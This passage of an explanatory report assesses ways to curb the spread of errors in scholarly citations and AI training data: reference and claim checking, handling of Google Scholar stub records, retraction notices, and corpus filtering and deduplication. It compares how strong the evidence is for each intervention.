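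The evidence is mixed on how well journals already screen references. The head of Grounded AI told *Nature* that its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of accepted papers, most nonexistent references survived. Both could be true if journals keep out many invented references by rejecting whole papers, often for other reasons, but seldom remove them from papers they publish.

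Better screening would be worth the effort if copying is common. Raising s from 14.7% to 50% would lower the long-run share of wrong statements from 5.2% to 1.6%, assuming M is 2%, R is 20% and errors have no exposure advantage.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

A reference checker confirms that a cited source exists and that its bibliographic details are correct. It would therefore approve a paper that cited the 1980 opioid letter without mentioning that the letter was about hospital patients. Catching this error requires a person or program to compare the paper's claim with the letter.

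Software can find false statements fairly well in at least one setting, peer reviews. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests models on 1,161 real reviews, including 20 in which people had identified false statements. A model trained for the task flagged 272 reviews, including all 20. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, caught 17 and wrongly flagged about three others.

That is far better than the same model did at checking references, although errors were also rare here. One likely reason is that a checker can compare a statement in a peer review with the one paper it concerns, whereas to establish that a paper doesn't exist, it has to search everywhere the paper might appear. The catch rate is uncertain because there were only 20 errors, and people may have overlooked others that the models also missed.

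Wrong claims are also more common than nonexistent references, so flags on claims are more likely to be right. Suppose a checker catches 85% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 169 of every 1,000 medical quotations are wrong. The checker would flag 144 of those and 83 correct quotations, so 63% of its flags would be right. Among 1,000 references with 0.39% nonexistent, only about 3% of its flags would be right.

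Claim checking requires the full text of the source, which may be behind a paywall. Like the audits of Google's answers, it can also miss an omitted qualifier or a mistake copied from the source. Many of the amyloid papers, for example, would pass a check against the review they cited.

### Making errors less visible

An author who looks up a nonexistent paper in Google Scholar may find a stub record and take it as confirmation. Suppose 40% of writers look up their references, but half of them accept an error because they find a stub record for it. Only 20% of writers would then catch the error, and with M at 2%, the long-run share of references that are wrong would be 9.3% instead of 4.9%.

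Google could hide stub records unless a user asks for them, but this would make some print-only books harder to find. Alternatively, it could state plainly that it has never seen the work. Tay suggests that warnings of this kind could help. The current label, "[CITATION]", did not prevent the nonexistent Williamson paper from being cited 43 times, but some of the citing authors may never have seen the label.

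Loose matching can cause errors even in indexes without stub records, such as OpenAlex. Tay points out that software may link a nonexistent reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gets a false citation, and the error becomes harder to see.

Search engines could also rank pages by where their content came from. The simplest way would be to demote machine-written pages. But in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, generated pages were correct more often than the originals, so this would have demoted some of the best results. The penalty would also miss errors made by people, and detectors sometimes mistake human writing for a machine's.

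A more promising version would group pages that draw on the same source. If eight of the top ten pages about earplugs came from one summary, a search engine could show one of them and give the other seven places to pages with independent information, perhaps including the study. The search engine would need data on where each page got its facts, which most pages don't record.

A "Written by AI" label doesn't tell readers whether a page is accurate, and it disappears when someone copies a sentence into their own article. AI summaries can also influence readers who say they trust other sources more, as in the experiment with user reviews.

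A label that identifies the error itself is much more useful, at least to a language model, as Gracia's test with corrected EU laws showed. But someone has to find the error first.

### Correction after publication

A retraction notice appears on the retracted paper's page, so it mainly reaches people who open that page. If only 20% of writers check the source, the other 80% take the claim from later papers, which carry no notice. Retraction therefore depends on writers checking sources, which would also have limited the original error.

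The evidence suggests that retraction helps but falls far short of stopping the spread. Memon and colleagues found that widely cited papers in particular lose citations after retraction. But authors were still citing about half of the retracted papers that Gracia traced, for whatever reason, a year or more after retraction.

Journals could also use a citation index to find and write to authors who have cited a retracted paper. This would address papers that repeat the error as well as the original. Its effect depends on how many authors respond. If 100 papers repeat a claim and ten authors correct theirs, a writer who finds the claim through one of those papers will still see an uncorrected version 90% of the time. To show whether the error spreads less, a trial would therefore have to count how often new papers repeat it, as well as how many authors make corrections.

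A faulty reference can be corrected fairly quickly when the researcher it names notices it. Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the journal name was wrong and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the reference in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. Nobody would have received such a notification if the reference had named an invented author.

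AI assistants can't reliably learn from their training that a paper has been retracted, because a corpus often contains the paper without any mention of its retraction. When an assistant retrieves a paper, a program could instead check whether it has been retracted and, if so, put a warning beside the text. Some software for authors and publishers already checks for retracted works, including bibCheck, which Cabanac helped develop. Gracia's results with labelled corrections suggest that a model would usually take such a warning into account. The method would fail if the assistant retrieved a blog post about the study instead, or a copy of the paper that the program couldn't identify.

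### Cleaner training corpora

Developers can try to remove errors before training. The crudest method is a keyword filter that deletes every page containing a known error. A filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete the papers that use the phrase, but also the articles that explain how it arose, the news reports about it and any correction that quotes it. A model trained on the remaining pages might never produce the phrase by itself, but if the phrase later appeared in a search result, nothing in the model's training data would have identified it as nonsense.

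Most summary errors don't contain a distinctive phrase. A filter for "earplugs" and "25 minutes" would delete the accurate summaries along with those that omit the hospital. A better filter would separate pages that endorse a claim from pages that reject it, as Liu did with articles about false facts. That is harder to automate, since the two models that labelled Liu's articles disagreed widely on some facts.

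Removing duplicates from training data reduces how often a model is trained on a copied error, but it also removes copies of the correct version. About 4,100 references to the 1973 physics paper were correct and 196 were wrong, with 45 distinct misprints. If a developer kept one copy of each version, one correct reference and 45 wrong ones would remain. Developers usually remove duplicate pages or long passages, not single references, but the same thing can happen to facts when many sites carry an identical accurate text and a few carry different inaccurate ones. Removing duplicates also does little about an error that is worded differently on each site.

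A copy of the web from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would exclude most machine-written errors, but it would keep the human ones and lack every later correction. A copy from 2016 would contain hundreds of papers that cited the opioid letter approvingly, but not the warning that the journal added in 2017. Keeping human-written text in the corpus protects a model against collapse, but it also keeps the human errors.

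Developers could keep the faulty page and attach the correction to it, so that the model trains on both and on the connection between them. Gracia's labels worked in prompts, so it would be reasonable to try them in training, though they may not work there.

### Which interventions have the best evidence

The case for identifier-only citation is the strongest, but only for preventing nonexistent references. There is a clear reason it should work, and the results of small tests are consistent with it. The case for correcting references against a database is the next strongest. That method had a larger test, but the answer key was partly circular.

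Software screening followed by human review is also well supported. ICLR and ACL used it to stop real papers with nonexistent references, though neither conference could count what it missed. Claim checking addresses a more important problem, but the encouraging result from peer reviews is based on just 20 errors. Labelled corrections worked almost perfectly for models in a very easy test. The evidence on retraction covers thousands of papers, but it is observational and shows only a partial effect.

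Five interventions are supported mostly by reasoning about how they should work: penalties, changes to stub records, ranking by provenance, general AI labels, and corpus filters aimed at particular false claims. Some of that reasoning suggests they could backfire.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the first error or the first reader, rather than whether later writers copy the error less. The main exception is Liu's editing experiment, where the edits made almost no difference while the false claim remained available elsewhere.
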